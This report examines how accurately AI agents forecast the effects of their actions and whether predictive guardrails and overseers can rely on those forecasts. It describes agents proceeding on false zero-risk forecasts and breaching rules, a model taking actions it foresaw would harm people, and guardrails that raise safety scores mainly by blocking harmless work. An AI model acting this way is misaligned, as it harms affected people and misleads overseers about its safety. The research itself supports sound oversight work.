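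Language models had to predict the next board under two conditions. In one, they received the orders of all seven players. In the other, they received only one player's orders, as an agent would when considering its own move. Both conditions require knowledge of the rules, but only the second requires anticipating the other players. The difference can be written as:

P(result | own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | own orders) × P(result | all orders)

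The sum covers every combination of orders the others might give. If there is a 40% chance that a rival sends an army to the province the agent wants, the agent's army has a 60% chance of getting in. Even a forecaster who knows the rules perfectly needs the 40% figure to work out the 60%.

The researchers tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, with instructions alone. They also fine-tuned (further trained) two much smaller open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples of the task. The table shows how often each model predicted the entire next board correctly. Movement phases are the rounds in which players' orders interact most.

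| Forecaster | All phases, every player's orders | All phases, own orders only | Movement phases, every player's orders | Movement phases, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Simple rule: the orders given all succeed, and nobody else moves | 51.1% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

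In movement phases, no model given only one player's orders beat the simple rule that assumes the other six players do nothing. That assumption is nearly always false, and the rule was right only 1.9% of the time. The models had learned much about the game's rules, but trying to predict the other players' actions had added almost nothing to their accuracy.

The exact-board score counts a forecast as wrong if even one unit is misplaced. Suppose a board has five independent contests like the one above, each with a 60% chance of going the agent's way. Even a perfect forecaster who had to name a single board would be right only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. The low scores therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the task. But on a more lenient score that checks each unit separately, Qwen3-8B still did only slightly better than copying the current board unchanged. It scored 84.3 out of 100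 when given only its own player's orders, while copying scored 81.5.

The models could also have predicted the other players' orders more accurately. Qwen3-8B got 30.7% of them right and GPT-6-Sol got 20.7%, while DipNet, an older program trained on far more human games, got 45.9%. But even when the researchers combined DipNet's predicted orders with the exact rules, the resulting board was right in only 0.1% of movement phases.

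### Why more data and larger models helped little

Training the smaller Qwen model on 320,000 examples instead of 20,000 raised its score from 59.7% to 88.4% when it had every player's orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% when it had one player's. With one player's orders, its score in movement phases stayed below 2%. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters made almost no difference to its overall score with one player's orders.

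Showing the models earlier rounds did not solve the problem either. With up to ten previous rounds, GPT-6-Sol's score rose from 7.5% to at most 11.9%, and GPT-6-Luna's fell. In separate games where players could talk, adding the messages a player had sent and received barely helped.

This is probably because the examples contain plenty of information about the rules, which are the same in every game, but much less about what a particular player will choose next. Two players in the same position may have different plans. A larger model can learn the rules more thoroughly, but it still can't infer a player's plan if its input contains no evidence of it.

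These scores are not an upper limit on current AI. GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna ran with low reasoning effort, could not call a rules program, and received neither the map nor a list of legal orders. They made some of their errors by misapplying the rules. When GPT-6-Sol only had to predict the other players' orders and the rules program worked out the result, its score rose to 17.1%. Ni and colleagues did not test human players, so the study does not show whether people would have done better.

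### Why the market was easier

The other test used trading records from Polymarket. The models had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when given every trader's orders and 60.2% when given only one trader's. GPT-6-Sol's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 48.5%.

The drop was smaller mainly because the agent in three-quarters of the test cases was a trader placing an order worth at least a tenth of the previous day's trading. An order that size can move the price by itself. For Qwen3-1.7B, knowing the other traders' orders added only about one percentage point in these cases, compared with about 22 points when the agent placed no order. GPT-6-Sol gained about six points in both. The task was also easier, since a forecast of "up" can be correct despite many errors about individual traders.

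An overseer can apply this by asking how much of the result the agent controls. When an agent deletes files, it almost entirely determines how much disk space is freed, but whether teams respond by keeping private copies depends almost entirely on the teams. The agent's accuracy in predicting freed space is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in predicting whether teams will keep private copies.

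### Comparing actions and making plans

An agent choosing between actions has to forecast the result of each one, including those it will not take. Logs don't contain the results of actions nobody took, but the Diplomacy rules program can compute them. Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's orders with alternatives, held the other players' orders fixed, and checked whether the models correctly predicted the changes to the board.

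When the new orders made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of cases if it wasn't given the other players' orders, and in 29.4% if it was. A model that has to predict what others will do may predict something different for each of the agent's options, and then attribute the resulting difference to the agent's choice. One remedy would be to use the same assumptions about everyone else for every option.

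The GPT-6 models had a different problem. Given every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol wrongly predicted a difference in 83.3% of such cases, partly because it often gave different answers when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. An overseer could easily detect this inconsistency by asking for the same forecast several times.

Errors also grew when the models forecast several rounds ahead. On the more lenient score, Qwen3-8B scored 55.4 in the fifth round when it built each forecast on its previous one, and 86.5 when it received the true board each round. When it was given every player's orders, it scored 94.1 even when building on its own forecasts. Most of the growing error therefore came from failing to anticipate the other players, rather than from the number of rounds.

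The researchers then had a program play ten rounds inside a model's simulation of the game. A game counted as a success if the program finished with at least as many supply centers, the map locations that players compete for, as it started with. When Qwen3-8B simulated the other players, 82.8% of games succeeded, but when the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game against DipNet, 42.2% did. With GPT-6-Sol simulating the other players, the success rate fell from 83.6% to 39.8%. When the program played in the real game from the start, it succeeded 65% of the time. Part of that advantage came from being able to respond to each new board, which the program could not do when its orders were replayed.

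Considering more options can make this overconfidence worse. Suppose an agent compares ten actions that are all worth nothing, and its forecasts have random errors with a typical size of $1,000. On average, the action that looks best will appear worth about $1,500, because choosing the highest forecast tends to select the one with the most favorable error. Ni and colleagues found the same effect in Diplomacy. When the model had only the agent's orders, the gain it predicted for the chosen action grew with the number of options, but the actual gain did not.

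Forecasts were useful for training even when they were inaccurate. A program trained on 1,000 real games and 1,000 imagined ones succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 54% for one trained on 2,000 real games. But all the tests of plans used opponents with a fixed strategy, so they do not show how well the plans would work against people who notice what the agent is doing and adapt.

### Predicting the results of experiments

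AI systems do much better at predicting the results of experiments, which also measure the effects of actions.

In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to simulate people's answers with and without each treatment, and used the difference as its forecast of the effect. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and matched or beat those of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about in training.

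The behavioral study allows a more direct comparison. Individual researchers' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.61 with the results. Combining the forecasts of 119 experts raised this to 0.87, and GPT-4's combined forecasts reached 0.89. Since averaging removed much of the individual error for people, part of an AI's apparent advantage over a single expert may come from combining many attempts.

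Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether AI also gets the sizes of effects right. Language models read the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and forecast the effects the economists would find. To keep the models from recalling results, Vivalt used only results that first became public after the model's training data ended, and turned off web search. The models also had to report any results they recognized. They reported none in the studies Vivalt kept, but recognized some in studies that Vivalt had already excluded because their results had leaked earlier.

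OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, half of the forecasts would be within about half a point of the reported effect. The table compares squared errors, which give large errors extra weight.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
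|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

In the five earlier studies that Bowen analyzed, professional behavioral scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no effect. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was almost 50% lower than that of assuming no effect. These results don't directly compare AI with experts, because they come from different experiments and Vivalt's main comparisons are with simple rules and past studies.

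Vivalt also found that the models' stated uncertainty was informative. The models gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so at close to that rate. They tended to be wider for effects that were harder to predict. If the same pattern holds for an agent's own work, an overseer could let the agent act on narrow forecasts and look more closely at wide ones.

AI forecasts are less accurate on some subjects than on others. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy across 276 field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary surroundings. Accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics literature, so the models' training data may have included some of the results. This makes the 78% figure harder to interpret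 than Vivalt's figures.

Experimental results are probably easier to forecast than Diplomacy boards because they are averages over many people, whose individual surprises largely cancel out. A Diplomacy board depends on what six particular players do in one round. To forecast that a reminder letter will persuade 3% more people to pay a tax, the forecaster does not need to know which people. The forecaster can also draw on many earlier experiments that resemble the new one.

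The storage agent faces both kinds of question. It might forecast fairly well what share of teams will start keeping private copies after a clean-up, because that is an average over many people. Predicting whether the reporting team still needs one particular folder is more like predicting a Diplomacy move, and skill at predicting averages is not enough for that.

Experiments also make forecasting easier by specifying the treatment and the outcomes in advance. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when the description of the study was longer. The models wrote 14,103 possible questions from the study plans, but only 1,459 matched a result closely enough for the main analysis. The test could therefore measure accuracy only on effects that economists had thought to measure and report, so, like the environmental audits, it reveals little about effects nobody had in mind.

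### What AI may do better, and what limits any forecaster

AI's clearest advantages are speed and low cost. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A company wouldn't do that before deleting a folder, so without an agent's forecast it would often have none. An agent can also read every program on a shared system to see which ones mention the folder, which few people would do in full.

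AI can also examine many more combinations of circumstances. Ten true-or-false conditions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. That is too many to ask a person to forecast, but Alexander suggests that an AI system could forecast them all for a modest extra cost. Comparing the conditional forecasts for cases that differ only in the agent's action would then give a forecast of that action's effect. At least one company already tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

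Combining forecasts helps up to a point. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone finished 4.51 points behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots were typically only about two points behind. But in summer, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Adding weak forecasters hurt the team more than it helped. Combining 100 answers from one agent to the same question has a different limit, because they may all rely on the same outdated document.

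Training on past outcomes is more promising. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a model on individual responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than before fine-tuning. Ni and colleagues' small fine-tuned models also beat GPT-6-Sol in Diplomacy. A company that records what happens after each deletion could train an agent on those records. However, the Diplomacy results suggest that the agent would learn how the storage system works much faster than it would learn what other teams intend.

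Past outcomes are a poor guide when the world starts to change in new ways. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a small set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Some experts doubt that these errors show a special weakness, but an agent that relies on its past record could make the same kind of error when a company replaces its storage system.

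Forecasts are also limited by information the forecaster lacks. When someone else has that information, as the reporting team does, asking for it can help a great deal. In Diplomacy, having the other players' orders roughly tripled the share of boards that Qwen3-8B forecast correctly. Diplomacy players have good reason to keep their orders secret, but people in most offices are more willing to share what they know, so asking is often the easiest way to improve a forecast.

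In other cases, nobody has the information yet. If the reporting team has not decided whether next year's report will use the old figures, neither asking the team nor using a better model will produce a reliable answer. The agent can at most give a sensible probability and say what the forecast depends on. Asking may also make the forecast out of date, because a team that learns about a planned deletion may change its plans.

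## What happens when an agent acts on its own forecasts

A forecast prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. Developers try to ensure this with predictive guardrails, which forecast an action's effects and warn about or block the action before the agent takes it. These developers report large gains in safety, but a more detailed test showed that a guardrail can raise safety scores even when its forecasts are wrong.

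### How a predictive guardrail works

An ordinary guardrail checks whether an action looks dangerous when the agent proposes it, so it misses actions that only cause damage later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to get a project running in the programming language Python. The agent changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project runs, but other programs that relied on the old version stop working, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

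SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. It works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model acting as the world model receives the proposal, the current screen, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of safety rules.
3. The model forecasts what the screen will show next. It also forecasts how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can undo.
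4. The model lists the rules that these effects would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is low enough, the agent acts. Otherwise the guardrail blocks the action and explains why, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a fixed number of attempts.

If the storage agent proposed deleting the old folder, a good forecast would include the possibility that a yearly report needs it. The agent could then propose moving the folder to a cheaper disk instead.

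The longer-term forecast is a description in words rather than a simulation of each later step. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because errors build up when a model bases each prediction on its previous one, as happened in the Diplomacy tests.

With the SafePred guardrail, an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, followed the safety rules in 99% of 100 computer tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, compared with 87% without it. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 22% to 35% with the guardrail. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages to hijack the agent, rule-following rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and task completion from 63.1% to 97.6%.

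Most of these gains came on tasks with immediate risks. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term, and their percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carried long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of those 44 tasks without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. Subtracting the short-term tasks from the totals shows that it completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without. The paper lists a 35% success rate for these tasks, but that is the figure for all 100. The results are therefore weak evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm.

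A later system gives better evidence that forecasts help. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail model called Vanguard, trained on 75,180 examples from simulated agent runs, each cut off at a decision point. Vanguard first summarizes what will probably happen next, then uses the summary to judge whether the run is safe. Training rewarded summaries that matched the actual continuation and summaries that led to correct judgments. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sets up graphics software and later plans to update a shared driver for another task. The update would stop the graphics software from working.

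Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or the agent behaved unsafely in 7.1% of cases on average with Vanguard, compared with 39.7% with no guardrail and 23.0% with six other defenses. On the one benchmark that also measured ordinary work, the agent completed 68% of tasks with or without Vanguard.

Xiong and colleagues also used three of the benchmarks to test how much the forecasts contributed. When Vanguard skipped the summary and judged each run directly, the rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. For a version trained without forecasting, it was 14.9%. When the researchers supplied a summary of what actually happened next, the rate was 5.2%. Vanguard's forecasts therefore provided about 70% of the benefit of knowing the future. They were less useful early in a run. When Vanguard could see only the first quarter, the rate was 28.0%, still below the 43.2% average with no guardrail.

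A guardrail can also use forecasts to limit the agent's options. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the situation an action will lead to and removes any tools that could cause irreversible harm there, before the agent chooses its next step. On the ToolEmu benchmark, this raised a GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while its score for useful work fell from 0.25 to 0.22. Both scores matter because an agent can avoid harm by doing less.

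### Advice compared with blocking

These studies mostly measured whether agents with guardrails were safer overall. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps between a forecast and a safer action, using two test environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office tasks with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks such as cleaning a fan.

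Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it received no forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked each eligible action and blocked any it forecast to be too risky, and the agent then had to propose a different one. In the main tests, the same model served as both agent and forecaster.

The table shows scores for digital tasks on a scale of 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent oversteps its limits, and the completion score includes partial credit for unfinished work.

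| Agent | Safety: no forecasts | Safety: optional advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: no forecasts | Completion: optional advice | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

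Blocking raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but it also reduced how much work three of them completed. GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, gained 5.8 points for safety and lost 4.7 for completion.

Optional advice lowered the safety scores of Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM's drop of 1.9 points may be due to chance, since Qwen's score without forecasts varied by two points across three comparisons. Qwen's drop is more convincing because it recurred with other forecasters. Its score fell by 3.4 points with its own forecasts, 5.9 with Gemini's and 4.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

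The household results were less favorable to blocking. The share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, but the other three agents' shares fell by between 0.6 and 7.1 percentage points. These figures also seem noisy. When advice was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast, yet its share fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Forecasts cannot have caused that drop, so other differences of five or six points may not mean much either.

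Blocking was also expensive. Companies usually pay for language models by the token, a small piece of text. Blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens as working without forecasts on digital tasks, and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Much of the increase came from repeating the history and rules for every check and from asking the agent to revise blocked actions. The extra expense could be reasonable for checking an irreversible deletion, but not for checking every file the agent opens.

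### How agents responded to forecasts

When advice was optional, the agents asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. On digital tasks, they changed their next action after about 90% of the forecasts that Zhao and colleagues could link to a following action. But only 0% to 20% of unsafe actions, depending on the agent, were recorded as becoming safe. An overseer who saw how often the agents changed their plans could therefore overestimate how much the advice helped.

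Agents may also have treated a favorable forecast as permission to proceed. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because it could not withdraw the report once filed. The forecast gave a risk of zero, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule. In another run, an agent also relied on a zero-risk forecast before publishing something, but it had already checked the facts, and the evaluator found no breach. Zhao and colleagues describe only a few such cases, so it is unclear how often false reassurance explains the lower safety scores.

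Blocking an action does not guarantee that the agent will replace it with a safe one. In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow that strip to be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecast risk was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, even though the forecast included the fact that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. The first forecast had correctly identified the danger, but the guardrail allowed the same action after the precaution failed.

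Agents can also foresee some risks without a guardrail. One agent with no access to forecasts turned off an electric fan before cleaning it because it had noted the risk of a shock in its reasoning. A separate forecasting step helps only when it identifies something the agent would have missed or ignored.

### How well the models forecast risk

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, using recordings of earlier runs. Seven models received the start of a run and the agent's next proposed action, and forecast whether particular actions in the run would break a safety rule and, if so, which one. The forecasts covered up to six actions on digital tasks and three on household tasks, including the proposed action.

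Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, and publishes a version containing people's private details. The correct forecast is "safe" for the first two actions and "risky" for the third. If the agent then sends a harmless acknowledgment, the correct forecast for that action is "safe" again.

Recall, the share of risky actions that the models flagged, often fell sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy held up. This can happen because most actions are harmless, so a model that almost always predicts "safe" is usually right. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it forecast later actions directly, and some models' recall on household tasks recovered at later steps.

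Giving models the full rules for a task could also improve recall, compared with giving them general safety guidance or rules from other tasks. A forecaster that hasn't been given a company's record-keeping rule is unlikely to warn that a deletion will break it.

This test does not exactly measure how well models forecast indirect consequences. To forecast the sixth action in a run, a model has to guess what the agent will do between the first action and the sixth, so some of its errors are about the agent's choices and not the effects of the first action. The test also would not count the storage agent's failed report, because the report fails without any further action by the agent. The results show that models often fail to predict how a run will continue, but they do not show how often models would miss a delayed effect of a single action.

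### When the forecasts were deliberately wrong

If a guardrail improves safety because its forecasts are good, making the forecasts worse should reduce the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this by corrupting the forecasts in the blocking condition. In some tests, they removed the explanation, damaged key words in it, or replaced it with unrelated text. In the most drastic test, they reversed the whole forecast, so the guardrail blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky.

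In another test, the guardrail checked actions directly instead of using forecasts. It ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where nothing the agent does affects the original, and compared the result with the safety rules. The table gives safety scores first and completion scores second.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
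| No forecasts | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Blocking, normal forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Blocking, reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Blocking, sandbox check | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three agents got their highest safety scores when the forecasts were backward, but their completion scores show that they got very little done. In digital tasks, an agent usually has to take harmless steps, such as opening a file, before it can take a harmful one, such as publishing private details. A guardrail that blocks the harmless steps probably stops the agent from ever reaching the harmful one.

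A higher safety score therefore does not show that a guardrail's forecasts were good, because blocking actions can raise the score even if the forecasts are poor. A fairer test would compare the guardrail with one that blocks the same number of actions at random. Any gain over random blocking would have to come from choosing the right actions to block.

The normal forecasts seem to have contained some useful information. Using them to decide what to block raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points and lowered its completion by only 1.2 points, which random blocking would be unlikely to achieve.

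The milder corruptions are harder to interpret because they left the forecast's basic judgment of "risky" or "safe" in place. When the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues take results like this as a sign that agents do not faithfully use what the forecasts contain, but with the judgment intact, the guardrail could still have been blocking the right actions. The result shows that Qwen's safety gain did not depend on the explanation. The drop in completion suggests the explanation had helped Qwen find an acceptable alternative after a block. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when its explanations were missing, damaged or irrelevant, so it may have relied on them more than Qwen did.

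### Why checking single actions was not enough

The sandbox check removes most of the uncertainty about an action's immediate effect, because the guardrail observes the effect. It raised Gemini's safety score by about ten points compared with normal forecasts, without reducing completion. But it made almost no difference to the safety of the other two agents, and all three still broke rules later in their runs.

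Actions that are acceptable individually can cause harm together. An agent might copy a client list into a shared folder, which its rules allow, and later give a contractor access to that folder for another purpose. A check can detect the risk in the second action only if it accounts for the client list already in the folder. A sandbox check also covers only the rules someone has written into it.

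Sandbox tests can also miss delayed effects. If the storage agent tested its deletion in a sandbox, the test would pass because nothing would break at once. The report would still fail five weeks later, unless someone had thought to run it in the sandbox too.

### When agents ignore or misread a simulator

Even an agent with access to perfect forecasts may not benefit from them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an optional simulator for tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes into place and controlling a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try a move and see what would happen before deciding whether to make it.

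Six of the nine models succeeded less often with the simulator than without it, two improved by one or two percentage points, and one did not change. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks and gained one point. Requiring the models to simulate every action before taking it made the average results even worse.

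These tests measured task success, not safety, and used older models than Zhao and colleagues did. But they isolate a problem that better forecasts would not solve. Qian and colleagues trace the failures to how agents decide what to simulate, how to interpret the result, and when to stop simulating and act. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Agents that used the simulator more often also tended to fail more often, although this may be partly because they used it more on harder tasks.

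The study also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Some models almost never used it. GPT-4o used it for about 0.2% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. The models that used it often chose an answer first, then ran a simulation to confirm it. If the answer was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that matched it, which made the mistake harder to correct. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should instead simulate several possible answers and compare them. A storage agent could similarly forecast what would happen if the folder were in use and if it were not, then look for evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

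An agent may also foresee harm and go ahead anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, for the UK AI Security Institute) found that an Anthropic model often took a harmful action in simulated tests, even in cases where it said, when asked separately, that the action would hurt real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

### Three links between a forecast and a safer action

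Forecasting makes an agent safer only if the agent or its guardrail makes a forecast, the forecast is right, and it changes the agent's action for the right reason. Weakness in any of these steps limits the benefit of improving the others.

Suppose a storage agent proposes 100 deletions that would each break something. It requests forecasts for 50 of them, the forecasts identify the harm in 60% of those cases, and the agent responds properly to half of the warnings. That prevents 15 of the 100 failures. Perfect forecasts would raise the number only to 25, because the agent would still request forecasts for only half the deletions and respond properly to only half the warnings. Requiring a forecast for every deletion, without improving the forecasts, would raise it to 30.

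The reason for the change matters because an agent can prevent harm by backing away from every warning, or by doing almost nothing. An agent that drops a deletion because the forecast contains the word "risk" will also drop harmless deletions, and may carry on when a real danger is described in milder terms. If it instead drops the deletion because the yearly report uses figures from the folder, it can copy those figures somewhere safe, tell the reporting team, and then delete the folder. An overseer can tell these cases apart by changing the details of the forecast and checking whether the agent's next action changes to match.

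## How to test an agent's forecasts of consequences

Before relying on an agent's forecasts, an overseer needs a record of how its earlier ones turned out. Building that record takes five steps:

1. Record each forecast before the agent acts, with an effect, a way to measure it, a date and a probability.
2. Record harmful effects that were not on the agent's list.
3. Choose simpler forecasts to compare with the agent's.
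4. Score them all.
5. Score them again in groups, according to how far ahead they look and how much the effect depends on other people's responses.

These steps test whether forecasts are right. An overseer can corrupt the forecasts to test separately whether the agent uses them properly.

### Recording forecasts and surprises

No outcome can count against a vague forecast such as "some programs may be affected". For one old folder, the storage agent could instead record these forecasts:

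| Effect | Measure | Days after deletion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled program fails because the folder is missing | An error log names a file from the folder | 30 | 1% |
| The same | The same | 400 | 3% |
| Someone needs a file from the folder | A request to the help desk | 400 | 4% |
| Any other harm that costs more than an hour's work | A report from any team, or an audit | 400 | 2% |

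The 400-day limit is long enough to include programs that run once a year. The last row gives a probability for effects the agent could not name, so surprises can be scored too. The company should store the record where the agent cannot change it.

The company also needs to know how often programs fail when nobody deletes anything. For following up environmental and other impact assessments, *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024) recommends starting such baseline work early, ideally before a project is approved, and monitoring the whole area the project influences, not just its site. For the storage agent, this means monitoring beyond the storage system, because the failed report would appear in another team's error log.

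The company can estimate how many surprises it misses by auditing a random sample. Suppose teams report five harmful deletions out of 1,000. An auditor then picks 200 of the 1,000 at random, asks every team that used those folders what went wrong, and only afterward reads the agent's forecasts. If the auditor finds four harmful deletions, the rate is 2%, which suggests about 20 in the full 1,000. The ordinary reports would then have missed about three-quarters of them. Four cases give only a rough estimate, and the true total could be from about five to 50.

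### Choosing comparisons

The simplest comparison is with the base rate, which has to be calculated from cases that came before those in the test. Otherwise it will have an unfair advantage.

Testers can also compare an agent's forecasts with a forecast that nothing will change. For storage use, the no-change forecast would be that next month's total will equal this month's. If the agent's forecasts are no more accurate than that, the agent has not shown that it understands what its actions do.

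The company should also ask a person who knows the system to forecast a sample of the same cases, using the same information and without seeing the agent's answers. The agent must not see the person's answers either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can appear to match human forecasters by finding their forecasts online and copying them.

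A company with enough data could also test an ordinary statistical program. In the trading test by Ni and colleagues, such a program correctly predicted the direction of the price 61.4% of the time when it had only one trader's orders, slightly more often than the best language model. The program had learned from far more trades, but a company choosing a forecaster would still want to know that it did at least as well.

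Comparisons can also reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested agents built on eight recent models on 287 questions about public events. The best agent's squared error was about 31% lower than the error from answering 50% every time. But on about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than that constant answer.

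### Scoring the forecasts

The company can use the same Brier score as ForecastBench:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability of harm, and y is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score is "strictly proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes.

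Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of which cause harm. A constant forecaster gives every action a 5% chance of harm. A selective forecaster gives a 60% chance of harm to ten actions, four of which cause harm, and a 1% chance to the other 90.

| | Constant forecaster | Selective forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on harmful actions | 5 × 0.95² = 4.5125 | 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.99² = 1.6201 |
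| Squared error on harmless actions | 95 × 0.05² = 0.2375 | 6 × 0.6² + 89 × 0.01² = 2.1689 |
| Brier score (total divided by 100) | 0.0475 | 0.0379 |
| Harms given more than a 50% chance | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The scores differ by less than 0.01, but the selective forecaster is much more useful. An overseer who checked every action with a forecast above 50% would catch four of the five harms with the selective forecaster and none with the constant one. The difference in scores looks small because harm is rare, so even a forecaster that always gives a 0% chance of harm scores only 0.05. The selective forecaster's score is 20% better than the base rate's, and this relative difference is more informative than the absolute one.

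The selective forecaster also gave ten actions a 60% chance of harm, but harm followed only four of them, a mismatch that the Brier score does not show separately. This matters when the overseer weighs risk against benefit. If a deletion saves $500 and a failure costs $1,000, a 60% risk means an expected loss of $600, and the agent should leave the folder alone. At 40%, the expected loss is $400 and the deletion is worthwhile. Stating 40% for those ten actions would also have improved the Brier score to 0.0339. However, ten forecasts are too few to prove overconfidence. If the true chance of harm was 60% each time, four or fewer harms would still occur about one time in six.

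With more data, an overseer can check calibration by sorting forecasts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often harm occurred. Calibration should not be the only test, because a more informative forecaster can be worse calibrated than one who always gives the base rate. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but one who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others is more useful despite being worse calibrated.

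Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% is also misleading. By that measure, the constant forecaster gets 95 actions right and the selective one only 93.

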